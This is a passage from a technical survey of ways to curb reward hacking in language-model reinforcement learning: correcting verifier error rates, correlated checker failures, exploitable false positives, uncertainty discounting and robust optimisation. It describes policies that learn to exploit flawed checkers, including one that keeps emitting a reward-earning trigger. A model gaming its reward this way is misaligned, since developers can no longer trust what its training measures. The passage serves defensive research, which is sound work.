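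El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both error rates from labelled examples and correct the advantages after normalisation. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code when they trained with existing reward models.

### Why error rates are not enough

All these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions the related assumption that errors on different answers are independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight answers, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it.

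Cai and colleagues tested a milder violation, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction and about 31–32% with either correction method. They also show that bias remains whenever the checker's errors are related to features that training can make more or less likely.

The extreme case is an exploitable false positive, a wrong answer that the checker gives the same reward of 1 as a correct one. Any transformation that uses only the verdict gives both the same effective reward, so separating them requires further information about the answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable false positives. They also report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes.

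Occasional access to an accurate checker provides some of that information. Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect one every ten steps largely restored accuracy in runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

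### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another option is to give the reward less weight where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and disagreement between annotators, and reduces a reward's weight as either grows. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds, and Singha also tested it on simulated robots, with synthetic annotators.

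The method can be used without knowing the direction of an error, but it assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty. If all ensemble members learned the same mistake, or all annotators prefer padded answers, they agree and the discount does nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe a measurement in which nine leading language-model judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones, so shared mistakes are a realistic concern.

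The effect of a discount that multiplies the reward also depends on where zero is. In the A, B, C example, the discount has to cut the exploit's score of 8 by more than three-quarters to bring it below B's score of 2. If every score were 10 lower, the exploit would score −2, and halving this to −1 would make the exploit more attractive. Bradley–Terry training does not determine the reward's zero, so a developer has to fix it before applying such a discount.

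### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under a reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best against the least favourable of these. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case improvement over that policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

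$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference policy. It grows very quickly when the policy makes an output common that was rare under the reference policy. The second term therefore penalises any departure from the reference policy that the rise in proxy reward does not account for.

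In the A, B, C example, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.57. The formula gives the policy trained on the raw reward with $\beta=1$ a worst-case change of −2.4 standard deviations, which is also its actual change. The policy trained with a cap at 2 has a worst-case improvement of 0.08 and an actual improvement of about 0.9. The capped policy therefore scores higher under the robust objective, although its average proxy reward is 1.7, compared with 7.4 for the policy trained on the raw reward.

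In five simulated environments, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence alone. The developer has to supply a value for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, even though nobody can observe the true reward directly. If the value is too high, the guarantee fails, and if it is too low, the policy stays unnecessarily close to the reference. The reference policy must also cover the outputs in question, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for outputs that the reference policy never produces.
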